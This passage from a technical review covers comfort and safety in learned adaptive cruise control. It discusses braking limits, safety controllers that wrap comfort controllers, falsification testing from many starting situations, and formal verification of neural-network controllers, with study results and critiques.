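Liu and colleagues' experiment involves only speed control, so it bears more directly on ACC. They limited the car's braking according to the formula

braking limit = (v² − w²) / (2 × gap)

and trained their controllers on recordings from a California motorway. On other recordings from the same road, the limit reduced average jerk from 0.84 to 0.68 metres per second cubed. In the best models, the average time gap also grew, from 1.24 to 1.52 seconds. Combining the limit with a better safety term in the reward brought the time gap back to 1.21 seconds, still with low jerk and no collisions.

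Liu and colleagues then tested the controllers on 1,881 car-following cases from the German recordings, which they had not used in training. The original controller collided in 15 cases on average. The better safety term reduced this to 8.5, but adding the braking limit raised it to 43.25, about five times as many. Liu and colleagues call this a slight increase and suggest that the limit may slow the car's response in emergencies.

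The formula supports their explanation. When both cars travel at the same speed, v² − w² is zero, and so is the braking limit. If the lead car then brakes, the following car can't brake until it is moving faster than the lead car. The limit therefore prevents early, gentle braking, and the following car has to brake harder later.

### A safety controller around a comfort controller

The last approach leaves comfort to one controller and collision avoidance to another. Althoff, Maierhofer and Pek, in *Provably-Correct and Comfortable Adaptive Cruise Control*, define the safe distance as the shortest gap at which the car can still stop without a collision if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. Every 0.1 seconds, their system does the following:

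1. The comfort controller proposes an acceleration for the next step.
2. The system calculates where the car would stop if it carried out this step and then made an emergency stop.
3. It compares this with where the lead vehicle would stop if it braked fully from now on.
4. If the car would stop behind the lead vehicle, the proposal goes ahead. If not, the car begins the emergency stop that passed the check in the previous step.
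5. During the emergency stop, the system keeps checking new proposals and returns control as soon as one passes.

The car therefore always has a checked emergency stop available. This guarantee assumes, for instance, that the lead vehicle can't brake at more than 10.5 metres per second squared and that measurement and braking errors stay within known bounds. It does not depend on how the comfort controller works, and Althoff and colleagues say that a manufacturer could replace that controller, even with a neural network, without recertifying the car's safety.

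The emergency stop starts gently and becomes harder. Most dangerous situations pass within moments, so the car usually returns to normal driving before it reaches full braking. However, the gentle start requires a longer safe distance. The table shows the effect for two cars travelling at 20 metres per second. The lead car immediately brakes at 10.5 metres per second squared, while the following car increases its braking at a constant jerk until it reaches 10 metres per second squared. The calculation leaves out measurement errors.

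| Jerk during the emergency stop | Time to reach full braking | Safe distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s³ | 1 s | 10.5 m | 0.5 s |
| 5 m/s³ | 2 s | 19.3 m | 1.0 s |
| 2.5 m/s³ | 4 s | 34.3 m | 1.7 s |

All three cars are equally safe under these assumptions. The gentler stop needs more room, so a driver who selects a short time gap cannot have a gentle emergency stop.

When another vehicle cuts in, the gap may suddenly be shorter than the safe distance. Braking fully at once would restore the safe distance fastest, but would startle the passengers and endanger the vehicles behind. Althoff and colleagues instead give the car a set time to restore the distance, assuming that the other vehicle brakes at no more than 2 metres per second squared. If the car can't do this with a jerk of at most 10 metres per second cubed, the system drops the jerk limit. If a collision is already unavoidable,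 the car brakes as hard as it can to reduce the impact.

The system also tries to predict cut-ins. Once a neighbouring vehicle has been far enough from the centre of its lane, and at a large enough angle, for half a second, the system treats it as if it had already cut in. The car can then start to slow down before the gap shrinks.

### What 31 people thought of it

Althoff and colleagues tested the new system with 31 people in a BMW driving simulator. Participants steered while either the new system or a conventional ACC controlled the speed, and they drove the same five scenarios with each. The new system's comfort controller was a model predictive controller, not a learned one. Participants rated comfort and their feeling of safety from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). A difference counts as significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less.

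| Scenario | Comfort: new / conventional | p | Feeling of safety: new / conventional | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle brakes fully | 3.87 / 3.58 | 0.159 | 4.16 / 4.13 | 0.431 |
| Lead vehicle changes lane and reveals a stationary one | 4.16 / 2.52 | 0.001 | 4.19 / 3.58 | 0.019 |
| Aggressive cut-in by a slower, braking vehicle | 3.35 / 2.81 | 0.026 | 3.68 / 3.06 | 0.014 |
| Smooth cut-in by a faster, accelerating vehicle | 4.68 / 2.19 | 0.001 | 4.94 / 3.97 | 0.001 |
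| Approach to the end of a traffic jam | 2.10 / 1.87 | 0.107 | 2.32 / 1.97 | 0.034 |

Comfort differed most in the smooth cut-in, where hardly any braking was necessary. There, 25 of the 31 participants said that the conventional system braked unnecessarily or too sharply, while one said this of the new system. The conventional ACC was set to keep a fixed time gap of 1.8 seconds, so it braked when a vehicle cut in closer than that, even though the vehicle was pulling away. The new system uses the safe distance, which is shorter when the other vehicle is faster, and this better measure of danger directly improved comfort.

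Comfort did not differ significantly between the systems when the lead vehicle braked fully or when the car approached a traffic jam. Both scenarios consist mainly of hard braking, and Althoff and colleagues think participants could not tell the systems apart.

The simulator did not move, so participants saw the braking but did not feel it. Their comfort ratings probably reflect whether the car's behaviour looked sensible, and can't establish whether its jerk was acceptable. The conventional system was also a modest baseline, since it responded to only one vehicle ahead and did not account for cut-ins.

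The results may not carry over to a learned comfort controller either. The safety guarantee would still hold, but a network that often proposed unsafe accelerations would repeatedly trigger the emergency stop, and passengers would feel each one begin. If the network were also trained with the safety system active, it would never collide, so it might learn to follow too closely and leave the braking to the emergency controller. Penalizing each intervention would discourage this.

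### When comfort and collision avoidance conflict

Whether smooth driving conflicts with collision avoidance depends mainly on how much room the car has when it starts to brake. For seated passengers, Bae and colleagues suggest limits of 2 metres per second squared for braking and 0.9 metres per second cubed for jerk. Within those limits, a car closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle that holds a constant speed needs 36 metres of room to match its speed. In an emergency, with braking of 8 metres per second squared and jerk of 20 metres per second cubed, it needs about 8 metres.

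The car can be both comfortable and safe with more than 36 metres available, but with 8 to 36 metres it has to exceed the comfort limits to avoid a collision. Limits on a policy's choices or output therefore need an emergency exception, just as written requirements do.

Sometimes another driver puts the car in this range by cutting in or braking hard. Responding earlier then helps only a little, and the controller must be allowed to brake uncomfortably hard. Althoff and colleagues' system allows harder braking in stages, so the car brakes no harder than the situation requires.

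In other cases, the car has to brake hard because it responded late to something it could already see. Braking earlier then improves both comfort and safety. In the traffic-jam scenario, for example, the new system was provably safe, but a car can satisfy the proof and still make its passengers uncomfortable by waiting until the last safe moment to brake. Of the 31 participants, 23 said they had wanted to intervene, and the average rating of the braking was between "late" and "very late".

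Relying on earlier, gentler braking limits how fast the car can safely drive. Althoff and colleagues assume a sensor range of 200 metres. If a stationary queue appears at that distance, a car that builds up to full braking over two seconds can stop in time from speeds up to about 195 km/h. If the car stays within Bae and colleagues' comfort limits, that maximum falls to about 94 km/h. A manufacturer that wants every such stop to be comfortable has to fit longer-range sensors or accept a lower maximum speed.

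## How are controllers tested from many different starting situations?

The same controller can drive well from one starting situation and badly from another. When the speed-matching controller from the worked example follows a lead vehicle and both are travelling at 20 metres per second, its desired gap is 35 metres. If it starts 40 metres behind, it accelerates gently, at 1.25 metres per second squared, to shorten the gap. If it starts 15 metres behind, it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, even though the gap isn't shrinking and there is no danger of a collision.

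An engineer can calculate both responses from k₁ and k₂. A neural network has no such formula, so it may approach smoothly from 40 metres and oscillate from 15, and the first run would not reveal the oscillation. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) found that, for one ACC network with four layers of 64 units, 3 percent of the possible inputs led to unsafe actions that ended in a crash. If testers picked starting points uniformly at random from all possible inputs, a single run would miss the fault 97 percent of the time, and 20 runs would all miss it more than half the time.

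### What has to vary

The initial condition consists of the gap, the speeds and the accelerations, but the rest of the situation matters too. A thorough test varies at least nine things:

- **Gap** and **closing speed** together determine how hard the car has to brake.
- **Current acceleration** matters because a car that is speeding up has to stop doing so before it can brake.
- **Lead-vehicle behaviour** includes steady driving, a partial slowdown followed by a recovery, and braking to a standstill.
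- **Cut-ins** shorten the gap at once. A gap that jumps from 40 to 15 metres is a different test from one that starts at 15, because some controllers also use their own past commands as inputs.
- **Slope** adds or removes acceleration, about 0.4 metres per second squared on a 4 percent gradient.
- **Load** weakens the response. With 400 kilograms of people and luggage, a 1,300-kilogram car accelerates 24 percent less for the same force.
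- **Delay** in the engine and brakes can turn a smooth controller into an oscillating one.
- **Sensor noise** passes into the commands. In the speed-matching controller, an error of 0.5 metres per second in the measured closing speed changes the request by 0.3 metres per second squared.

### Some starts rule out a comfortable ride

A car closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 20 metres ahead, with 5 metres to be kept, has 15 metres in which to match speeds. If the lead vehicle holds its speed, the car needs to brake at

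10² / (2 × 15) = 3.3 metres per second squared

or harder. A requirement that limits braking to 2 metres per second squared must fail from this start, whatever the controller. Counting that failure against the controller would be a mistake, and so would deleting the start, because the car still has to avoid the collision.

Testers can instead sort the starting situations before running them. The table does this for a lead vehicle at constant speed and a car that is neither accelerating nor braking when the test begins. "Comfortable" means the car can match the lead vehicle's speed while staying at least 5 metres behind it and within Bae and colleagues' limits for seated passengers (acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and jerk of 0.9 metres per second cubed). A collision is unavoidable if the cars touch even with emergency braking of 8 metres per second squared and a jerk of 20 metres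 per second cubed.

| Closing speed | Comfortable | Safe but uncomfortable | Unavoidable collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 17 m or more | 2.5 to 17 m | less than 2.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 41 m or more | 8 to 41 m | less than 8 m |
| 15 m/s | 78 m or more | 17 to 78 m | less than 17 m |
| 20 m/s | 127 m or more | 29 to 127 m | less than 29 m |

The boundaries move when other conditions change. If the car is accelerating at 1 metre per second squared when the test begins, a comfortable response to a closing speed of 10 metres per second takes 56 metres instead of 41.

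Each group of starting situations needs its own pass criterion. From a comfortable start, the car should meet every requirement, so the speed-matching controller fails when it brakes hard from 15 metres. From an uncomfortable start, the car should avoid the collision without braking much harder than necessary. From 20 metres, for example, braking at 4 metres per second squared is reasonable and braking at 8 is excessive. When a collision is unavoidable, the controller should be judged by the impact speed. A car closing at 10 metres per second from 5 metres away can still reduce its closing speed to about 7 metres per second before impact.

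The sorting also depends on what the lead vehicle might do. In *Computationally Efficient Safety Falsification of Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Koschi, Pek and colleagues call a state safe only if the gap is at least the safe distance, which allows for full braking by the lead vehicle. If the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the lead vehicle holds its speed at 20, a gap of 8 metres is just enough to avoid a collision. If the lead vehicle instead brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 33 metres.

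### Grids

The simplest way to choose starts is a grid, which combines a few values of each condition. Five gaps, five closing speeds and five accelerations make 125 starts. With five values for each of the nine conditions, the grid has 5⁹ starts, or about 1.95 million. At 100 seconds per simulation, one computer would need about six years to run them.

*Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (Ishihara, 2026) used a grid to train a gap controller. The controller follows rules such as "if the gap is long and the car is slow, accelerate hard", and small neural networks learn what counts as "long" and "slow" from manually controlled examples. The car has 80 seconds to bring the gap into a target range and must keep it there until 110 seconds have passed. The lead vehicle drives at a constant speed.

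Combining five values each for the lead vehicle's speed, the car's speed, the gap and the target range gave 625 starting situations. Ishihara removed 45 in which a collision was unavoidable or hard to prevent. Some of these collisions were avoidable. At its maximum braking of 2.8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 68 metres to eliminate a closing speed of 70 km/h, but the 45 included starts at that closing speed with a gap of 90 metres.

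Twenty training runs produced 20 controllers. On average, these controllers succeeded from 98.1 percent of the remaining 580 starts and collided in 10.5 of them, or 1.8 percent. Most of these collisions happened in the 30 starts where the car was closing at 50 km/h, so the collision rate in that group was between 18 and 35 percent.

All 20 controllers then succeeded from all 722 starts in a separate test. Ishihara says there were no collisions partly because no start had a closing speed of 50 km/h or more. The test was even easier than that suggests, since the highest closing speed among the listed starts was 25 km/h. The result shows that the controllers can handle new combinations of moderate conditions, but it is no evidence that they had overcome the problem seen in training.

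Ishihara also measured oscillation. From the training starts where they succeeded, the new controllers took an average of 22.8 seconds to settle, compared with 47.9 for controllers trained with a more conventional method and 14.6 for the manual examples. They left the target range an average of 0.48 times per run, compared with 1.35 and 0.21 respectively. These averages cover all successful starts, so they don't show which starts cause the oscillation. The study gives no figures for jerk, and a car could alternate between full acceleration and full braking every second without necessarily failing the task.

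Test results for one trained network don't carry over to another, so a network needs to be tested again after retraining. With the conventional method, the worst training run produced a controller that succeeded from 285 of the 580 starts, and the best produced one that succeeded from 539. *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Policy Represented by Fuzzy Rules* (2020) describes a similar problem in earlier work on speed control, where some learned policies drove appropriately but many others made the speed vibrate.

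### Random runs and what they prove

A grid can miss any fault that falls between its points. Random sampling can select any start in the range, and it lets testers put an upper limit on how often the controller fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. After 300 clean runs, testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the controller fails from at most about 1 percent of starts.

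As a rule of thumb, if no run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of runs. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, or five weeks of computing if each run takes 100 seconds. If engineers change the controller after a failure, the count starts again from zero.

The limit applies only to the distribution from which the testers drew their starting situations. Suppose that 2 percent of the starts are close cut-ins and that the controller fails in a third of those but never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 0.67 percent, so the 1 percent limit is correct. Yet 300 runs have a 13 percent chance of producing no failures. Those runs contain only about six close cut-ins, and six runs without a failure can't rule out a 39 percent failure rate in close cut-ins.

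If most random starts are comfortable, a good overall score is weak evidence that a controller handles emergencies well. It is better to sample each group separately, with 300 close cut-ins as well as 300 ordinary approaches. The same applies to the three groups in the table above.

### Search guided by robustness values

Random sampling makes no use of near misses. Guided search does, by means of robustness values:

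1. Simulate a few random starts and calculate the robustness value of each.
2. Choose new starts close to those with the lowest values, with an occasional jump elsewhere.
3. Repeat until a value is negative, which means a failure, or until the computing time runs out.

If a controller scores +0.6 from 40 metres and +0.2 from 25 metres, the search might try 15 metres next and find a failure. A random tester would record both results as passes and pick the next start at random.

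The search works poorly if the value hardly changes until the moment of failure, because the search then has nothing to guide it towards failing starts. A search guided by a single value that combines several requirements can also go wrong. In the worked example, it would look for bigger opening jolts and ignore the oscillation. Running a separate search for each requirement avoids this. The results of any such search are not a failure rate, because it deliberately concentrates on bad starts.

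In *NeuralExplorer*, Goyal and Duggirala have the tester choose a state, and a program searches for a start that leads to it. They train a neural network on a few dozen simulated runs to estimate how much the start must change to shift the car's state at a given time by a certain amount. The program runs a simulation from a random start, measures how far it ends from the chosen state, uses the network to adjust the start, and tries again. This method needs no equations for the car or its controller, and the network doesn't have to be retrained for a new target state.

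For ACC, the target could be a state with very hard braking, and the program would look for starting situations that produce it. Goyal and Duggirala did not test ACC, but Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022) applied an improved version, *NExG*, to four neural-network ACC controllers. NeuralExplorer used all 30 permitted simulations, and the remaining distance to the target was still 5 to 8 percent of the original. NExG, which moves in smaller steps and corrects its course, needed 6 to 17 simulations and reduced the distance to 0.3 to 1.6 percent of the original.

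Goyal and colleagues also compared NExG with S-TaLiRo, a widely used search tool guided by robustness values. S-TaLiRo used nearly all of its 150 simulations and on average failed to reach the target states. NExG reached them for three of the four controllers in an average of 9 to 15 simulations, after 11 or 12 minutes of training per controller. The targets were small, arbitrarily chosen sets of states that the study labels "unsafe". The cars are still about 80 metres apart in all of them, so the experiment shows how efficient the search is, not whether the controllers are dangerous.

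### Searching backward from a collision

Koschi and colleagues search backward from unsafe states, in which a collision is certain if the lead vehicle brakes fully. Their program steps back in time with random accelerations, and after each step it simulates forward to check that the real controller would still reach an unsafe state. It stops when it reaches a safe state, because it has then found a starting situation from which the controller can crash even though it had room to avoid the collision.

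They tried this on three hand-designed ACC systems and compared it with random simulation, 100 runs each.

| ACC system | Collisions found by random simulation | Collisions found by backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional-integral controller | 1 | 100 |
| Intelligent driver model | 11 | 100 |
| ACC with collision avoidance | 0 | 100 |

The backward search took less than half a second on average. By the rule of thumb, 100 random runs without a collision put the third system's collision rate below about 3 percent. The rate may well be that low, but the system still has a fault that a program can find every time.

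In one of the crashes, the car using that system was travelling at 42.9 metres per second, 238 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 18.9. Koschi and colleagues note that the car could have avoided the crash by braking earlier. Steady braking at about 3.5 metres per second squared would have been enough, even if the lead vehicle had braked as hard as it could.

They also tested a fourth system, whose designers had formally proved that it would not collide. The backward search found an error in the software generated from that design, and it found no more collisions after they corrected the error. Testing is therefore useful even when a controller's design has been proved safe, because the proof may not apply to the program in the car.

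Which search method finds more failures can depend on the road. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with cross-entropy sampling, which tries random manoeuvres and shifts towards those that work best. Both methods searched for manoeuvres that a simulated vehicle could use to make the ACC cars behind it crash while staying safe itself. In a single lane, cross-entropy sampling found about 528 failures per 1,000 simulations and reinforcement learning found 104. On a multi-lane road, reinforcement learning found 155 and cross-entropy sampling found 118. But reinforcement learning's simulations took more than three times as long there, so cross-entropy sampling still found more failures per hour of computing.

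All these searches are designed to find collisions or chosen states. Neither they nor Ishihara's tests measure the comfort of a learned ACC separately for each starting condition, although the same simulations could easily produce a table of peak jerk by gap and closing speed.

### Twenty-one versions of a cruise controller

The most detailed account of testing for comfort concerns a simpler system. In *Test Case Generation for Drivability Requirements of an Automotive Cruise Controller*, Formica and colleagues describe how they developed a cruise controller over eight months and tested every version. They designed it by hand, around a PID controller, and it only held a set speed, with no other vehicles on the road. It had to meet four requirements:

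| Quantity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Speed | Within 3 km/h of the set speed 30 seconds after each change, and staying there |
| Acceleration | Between −3.5 and +5 m/s² |
| Jerk | At most 10 m/s³ in either direction |
| Pitch acceleration (how abruptly the nose dips or rises) | At most 3 rad/s² |

The acceleration and pitch limits came from trying out manoeuvres on two of the authors in a driving simulator, and the jerk limit came from earlier research. Two people are too few to represent passengers in general, and the acceleration limit of 5 metres per second squared is far above what the comfort studies support.

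Each test varied the set speeds, the time between changes and, in later versions, the slope of the road. Formica and colleagues allowed up to 20 tests per version and found failures in 14 of the 21 versions. Finding a failure took 3.8 tests and 245.9 seconds on average. Six of the 14 failed only on speed, three only on comfort and five on both, and none broke the pitch limit.

The study's software can guide its search, but for these tests it drew the values at random because 20 tests are too few for guided search to work well. The study is therefore good evidence for testing from many situations, but it does not show that guided search beats random sampling. Nine of the 14 failures appeared within two tests. The hardest to find took 14 tests, so ten tests would have missed it.

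The jerk problems took several attempts to fix. An early version switched abruptly between throttle and brake, and the car decelerated at 11.1 metres per second squared. Limiting how quickly the PID output could change solved this on flat roads. Tests with slopes then produced random jerk spikes, caused by numerical errors in the simulator's vehicle model. The controller caused later spikes, which neither stronger smoothing nor a gentler S-shaped transition removed. Jerk violations stopped appearing in tests after the team used cubic curves to bring throttle and brake smoothly to zero and hold them there. Later changes prevented the two from acting together and kept the throttle signal from falling below 5, a drop that had caused another large spike.

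One of the remaining failures shows why failures should be sorted by whether the controller or the test is at fault. Formica and colleagues write that one version of the controller could not slow down by large amounts without breaking the acceleration limit. The largest reduction in the tests, from 150 to 50 km/h in 30 seconds, needs average braking of only 0.9 metres per second squared, and later versions passed, so the controller was at fault.

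The final version passed 20 random tests on a road with changing slopes. It also passed 50 tests with simulated annealing, a guided search that sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. By the statistics above, a controller that passes 20 random tests could still have a failure rate of up to 14 percent. The guided tests make a common fault less likely, but they don't lower that figure by a known amount.

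### From simulation to track and road

A simulator can make a controller look better or worse than it is. Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that their collision rates became more informative once every available action was within the comfort limits, because the rates then reflected the policy and not how abruptly the simulator let the car manoeuvre.

Adding real hardware is the usual next step. Formica and colleagues repeated their failed tests on a driving simulator with real pedals, a moving seat and a large screen. Some results changed. The hardware added noise to the pedal and steering signals, and it sampled every 10 milliseconds instead of every millisecond. Measured jerk depends on the sampling interval, so the same movement can exceed the limit of 10 when sampled every millisecond but stay within it when sampled every 10 milliseconds.

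Hardware tests are also slow. Starting and shutting down the simulator took ten minutes, someone had to be present throughout, and the team had to check 45 signal channels by hand for each version. Replacing a projector lamp took a few weeks. The team recommends choosing these tests carefully.

A test track adds real tyres, brakes and sensors, and a soft target can stand in for the lead vehicle. At five minutes each, 300 runs would take 25 hours, so track time is better used to check the simulator than to repeat all its tests. Testers can repeat a few starts from each group, including some that the car only just passed in simulation, and compare the measured robustness values with the simulated ones. If the two typically differ by 0.3, a simulated pass with a margin of 0.1 is weak evidence that the car would pass on the track.

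On public roads, testers give up most of their control over the starts. Li and colleagues' drivers could repeat planned manoeuvres only because they also controlled the lead vehicle, and other drivers still cut in. Deliberately creating dangerous starts on a public road would be unacceptable. What road driving does provide is a record of how often each kind of start occurs, which testers can combine with the results from simulation and track:

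overall failure rate = sum over all groups of (share of starts × failure rate in the group)

The controller that failed in a third of close cut-ins failed in 0.67 percent of all starting situations when close cut-ins made up 2 percent of them. In a city where close cut-ins make up 5 percent, it would fail in 1.7 percent.

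## Can good behaviour be proved for every starting situation?

A controller that passes 300 test runs may still fail from a start that nobody tried. A proof can cover every start in a range, including those between the points of a grid. Engineers have two main ways to construct such a proof for a learned ACC. In reachability analysis, they follow a whole set of starts forward in time. With invariant-set methods, they look for a region of states from which the car can always stay safe, then check that the controller never takes the car out of it.

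### Following a set of starts forward

Reachability analysis repeats a short calculation:

1. Describe the starts as a set, such as every gap from 79 to 100 metres combined with every speed from 30 to 30.2 metres per second.
2. Calculate a set that contains every acceleration the network could request from those states.
3. Use the equations of motion to calculate a set that contains every state the car could be in 0.1 seconds later.
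4. Compare this set with the requirement, then return to step 2.

If none of the calculated sets contains a forbidden state, no start in the range can lead to one. If a set does contain one, the result is usually "uncertain", because the calculated sets tend to be larger than the true ones and the car may never reach the forbidden state.

This overestimation can grow quickly, even for the speed-matching controller from the worked example. Write e for the gap's deviation from its final value and r for the lead vehicle's speed minus the car's own. The controller then requests an acceleration of 0.25e + r. With one crude update per second,

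new e = e + r

new r = r − (0.25e + r)

Suppose e and the speed difference r both start between −1 and +1. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, keeps only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. It puts the request between −1.25 and +1.25, and therefore the new r between −2.25 and +2.25. But the r term in the request cancels the old r, so the new r is −0.25e, which always lies between −0.25 and +0.25. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it treats r and the request as unrelated.

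| Time | True range of e | Interval estimate of e |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | ±1 m | ±1 m |
| 1 s | ±2 m | ±2 m |
| 2 s | ±1.75 m | ±4.25 m |
| 3 s | ±1.25 m | ±9.25 m |
| 4 s | ±0.8 m | ±20 m |
| 5 s | ±0.5 m | ±45 m |

The car is settling, but after five seconds the estimate is wider than the 35-metre gap and can no longer rule out a collision.

Tran, Cai and colleagues avoid most of this error with star sets in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (2019). A star set writes every quantity in terms of the same starting unknowns, so it preserves the fact that the new r is −0.25e. The networks they analysed consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. When a unit's input could be positive or negative, the exact method splits the set in two and follows both parts. The number of sets can grow at every step,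 so a faster version encloses them all in one box before continuing.

### The search for the critical start

Tran and colleagues first applied the method to emergency braking for a stationary obstacle. The controller was a network with layers of 50 and 30 units, trained by reinforcement learning. They tested a small set of starting conditions, with the car about 97 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 25 metres per second. Interval arithmetic and an older method became useless after two steps, while star sets stayed accurate for 50 steps, or 3.3 seconds of driving. The exact version of the star-set method took 831 seconds to run, and the faster version took 104.

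They then searched for the highest speed at which they could still prove the car safe. They started from a speed known to be safe and raised it in small steps until the result became uncertain. "Safe" here means that the car always has more time before a collision than it needs for full braking.

| Distance to obstacle | Highest speed proved safe |
|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 4 m/s |
| 50–60 m | 15 m/s |
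| 90–100 m | 26 m/s |

According to the paper's braking formula, full braking could stop the simulated car from about 35 metres per second within 50 metres. But the proof for distances of 50 to 60 metres only covers speeds up to 15 metres per second. Above that speed, the network may brake too gently, or the method may be unable to prove that the network brakes hard enough.

### An ACC benchmark that is easy to pass

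Tran and colleagues trained four ACC networks, with 3, 5, 7 and 10 layers of 20 units, to imitate a model predictive controller. The car starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 32 to 32.2 metres per second. The lead vehicle then brakes at about 2 metres per second squared. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds times the car's speed.

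The starting situations were divided into ten groups by the lead vehicle's position. The five-layer network was proved safe in all ten groups, the three-layer network in nine, the seven-layer network in seven and the ten-layer network in five. The five-layer proof took 51 minutes in total. Random simulations found no violations in the groups where safety wasn't proved, so the larger networks may be just as safe but harder to analyse. When the lead vehicle started 54 to 60 metres ahead, simulations found violations for all four networks.

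ARCH, a yearly competition for verification tools, still uses this scenario with a five-layer network. In the newest edition, all four tools proved the property for the full range of starts, in 0.12, 0.49, 2.9 and 3.2 seconds (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The fastest tool solved a slightly different problem, because it assumed that the network updates its request continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on another verification method, also uses the benchmark.

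The tools have improved a lot, but the proof establishes little about driving. A car that ignored the lead vehicle and held 30.2 metres per second would also pass under the benchmark's equations. From the worst start, it would be 67 metres behind the lead vehicle after five seconds, and the required gap at that speed is 52 metres. The gap would not fall below 52 metres until about 6.6 seconds, which is after the period the proof covers.

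### Staying inside a safe region

Invariant-set methods avoid the time limit. Take a car that can brake at up to 4 metres per second squared behind a vehicle at constant speed. If its closing speed is c, it can avoid a collision as long as

gap ≥ c² / 8

The safe region is the set of all states that satisfy this condition. At a closing speed of 8 metres per second and a gap of 8.5 metres, the car is just inside it, because it needs 8 metres to avoid a crash. If it brakes fully for 0.2 seconds, the closing speed falls to 7.2 metres per second and the gap to 7.0 metres. It now needs 6.5 metres, so it is still inside. If it instead brakes at only 1 metre per second squared for the same 0.2 seconds, it needs 7.6 metres but has only 6.9, so it can no longer prevent a crash.

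A program therefore has to check only one step from each state in the region. If that step always ends inside the region, a car that starts there stays there forever. The hard parts are finding the region and using a solver to check its infinitely many states, which can't be checked one by one.

In 2024, researchers used this approach on the code of four ACC controllers. Both vehicles could accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and brake at up to 4. The controlled car had to keep a gap of at least 5 metres and a time gap of at least 1 second. A model predictive controller passed every check, while a simple proportional controller failed. The intelligent driver model passed for the smallest safe region but failed for larger ones, which include more demanding states.

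The fourth controller was a network with 30 hidden units, trained with a reward for safety, efficiency and comfort. It failed for every region. A failure means that the car leaves the safe region, which can happen without a crash. In the failing cases, the lead vehicle brakes as hard as it can while the time gap is short, and the network brakes almost fully but not hard enough. Checking the network itself took about a minute. The proof attempt did not cover comfort, although comfort was part of the reward.

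### Checking the network without the car

It is easier to prove something about a network's output than about the resulting drive. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, trained three networks with 30 to 90 hidden units to copy a conventional ACC. They then checked three properties for every speed up to 50 metres per second and every distance up to 150 metres:

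- The requested acceleration stays between −3 and +1 metres per second squared.
- The network never requests acceleration when the vehicle ahead is too close.
- It never requests braking when that vehicle is far away.

All three networks met the first property, and the fastest proofs took 5 to 10 seconds. None met the other two properties exactly. With a tolerance of 20 metres, one network met the "close" property and another met the "far" property.

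The failures may be due to the property being checked rather than the networks. The printed formula for "too close" uses the relative speed of the two vehicles, although Demarchi and colleagues elsewhere define the safety distance by the car's own speed. Under the printed formula, a car that is 5 metres behind another and closing at 20 metres per second counts as far away, so the property forbids it to brake, and a sensible network should fail the check.

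Of the properties in these case studies, the acceleration property is the closest to a comfort requirement, but it doesn't limit jerk. A network could switch from +1 to −3 metres per second squared in one step of 0.1 seconds, a jerk of 40 metres per second cubed, and still satisfy it.

### A model learned from human driving

*Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data* (Lin, Verwer and Dolan, 2019) uses a model that is easier to analyse than a neural network. The model learns several driving modes from recorded traffic, each with a linear rule for acceleration, and learns when to switch between them. A translation program turns the learned model into about 1,500 lines of input for a reachability tool.

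The tool could not prove the learned model free of collisions. The recordings contained no near-crashes, so the model was never trained on hard braking. Even at a closing speed of 33 metres per second, the single-mode version brakes at less than 2 metres per second squared, although the car can brake at 4.

Adding a rule that brakes fully whenever the time gap falls below a threshold, such as two seconds, made the proof succeed. The proof also succeeded for a follower that accelerates at random, as long as the same rule could take over, so the safety comes from the braking rule, much as it does in Althoff and colleagues' system. The rule made the ride rougher. In simulations based on recorded traffic, it raised the multi-mode model's jerk score tenfold, from 0.0037 to 0.0373, compared with 0.0574 for human drivers. These scores are measurements, and the proof places no limit on jerk.

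### What the proofs cover

The table includes one further study, by Hashemi and colleagues, whose method can express more than distance.

| Study | Learned controller | Starts | Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues, emergency braking | Layers of 50 and 30 units | Obstacle 10–100 m away | Enough time left for full braking | Proved up to 4–26 m/s, depending on distance | 104 s for one 50-step analysis |
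| Tran and colleagues, ACC | 3 to 10 layers of 20 units | Gap 79–100 m, car at 30–30.2 m/s | Safe distance for 5 s | Five-layer network proved for all starts, others for some | 51 min for the five-layer network |
| Sasaki and colleagues | 5 layers of 20 units | Same | Same | Proved by all four tools | 0.12–3.2 s |
| Invariant-set study, 2024 | 30 hidden units | Every state in the safe region | Gap of 5 m and time gap of 1 s, without time limit | Disproved | About 1 min for the network |
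| Demarchi and colleagues | 30 to 90 hidden units | Speeds to 50 m/s, distances to 150 m | Request between −3 and +1 m/s² | Proved for all three networks | 5–10 s |
| Lin, Verwer and Dolan | Switching linear rules | 150 m behind, both at 22–33 m/s | No collision | Proved only with an added braking rule | Not reported |
| Hashemi and colleagues | 3 layers of 20 units | Same as Tran and colleagues' ACC study | Regain the safe distance within 0.3 s | Proved | 5.5–260 s |

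All but one of these properties concern distance or collision. None covers jerk, settling or oscillation.

### Why smoothness is harder to prove

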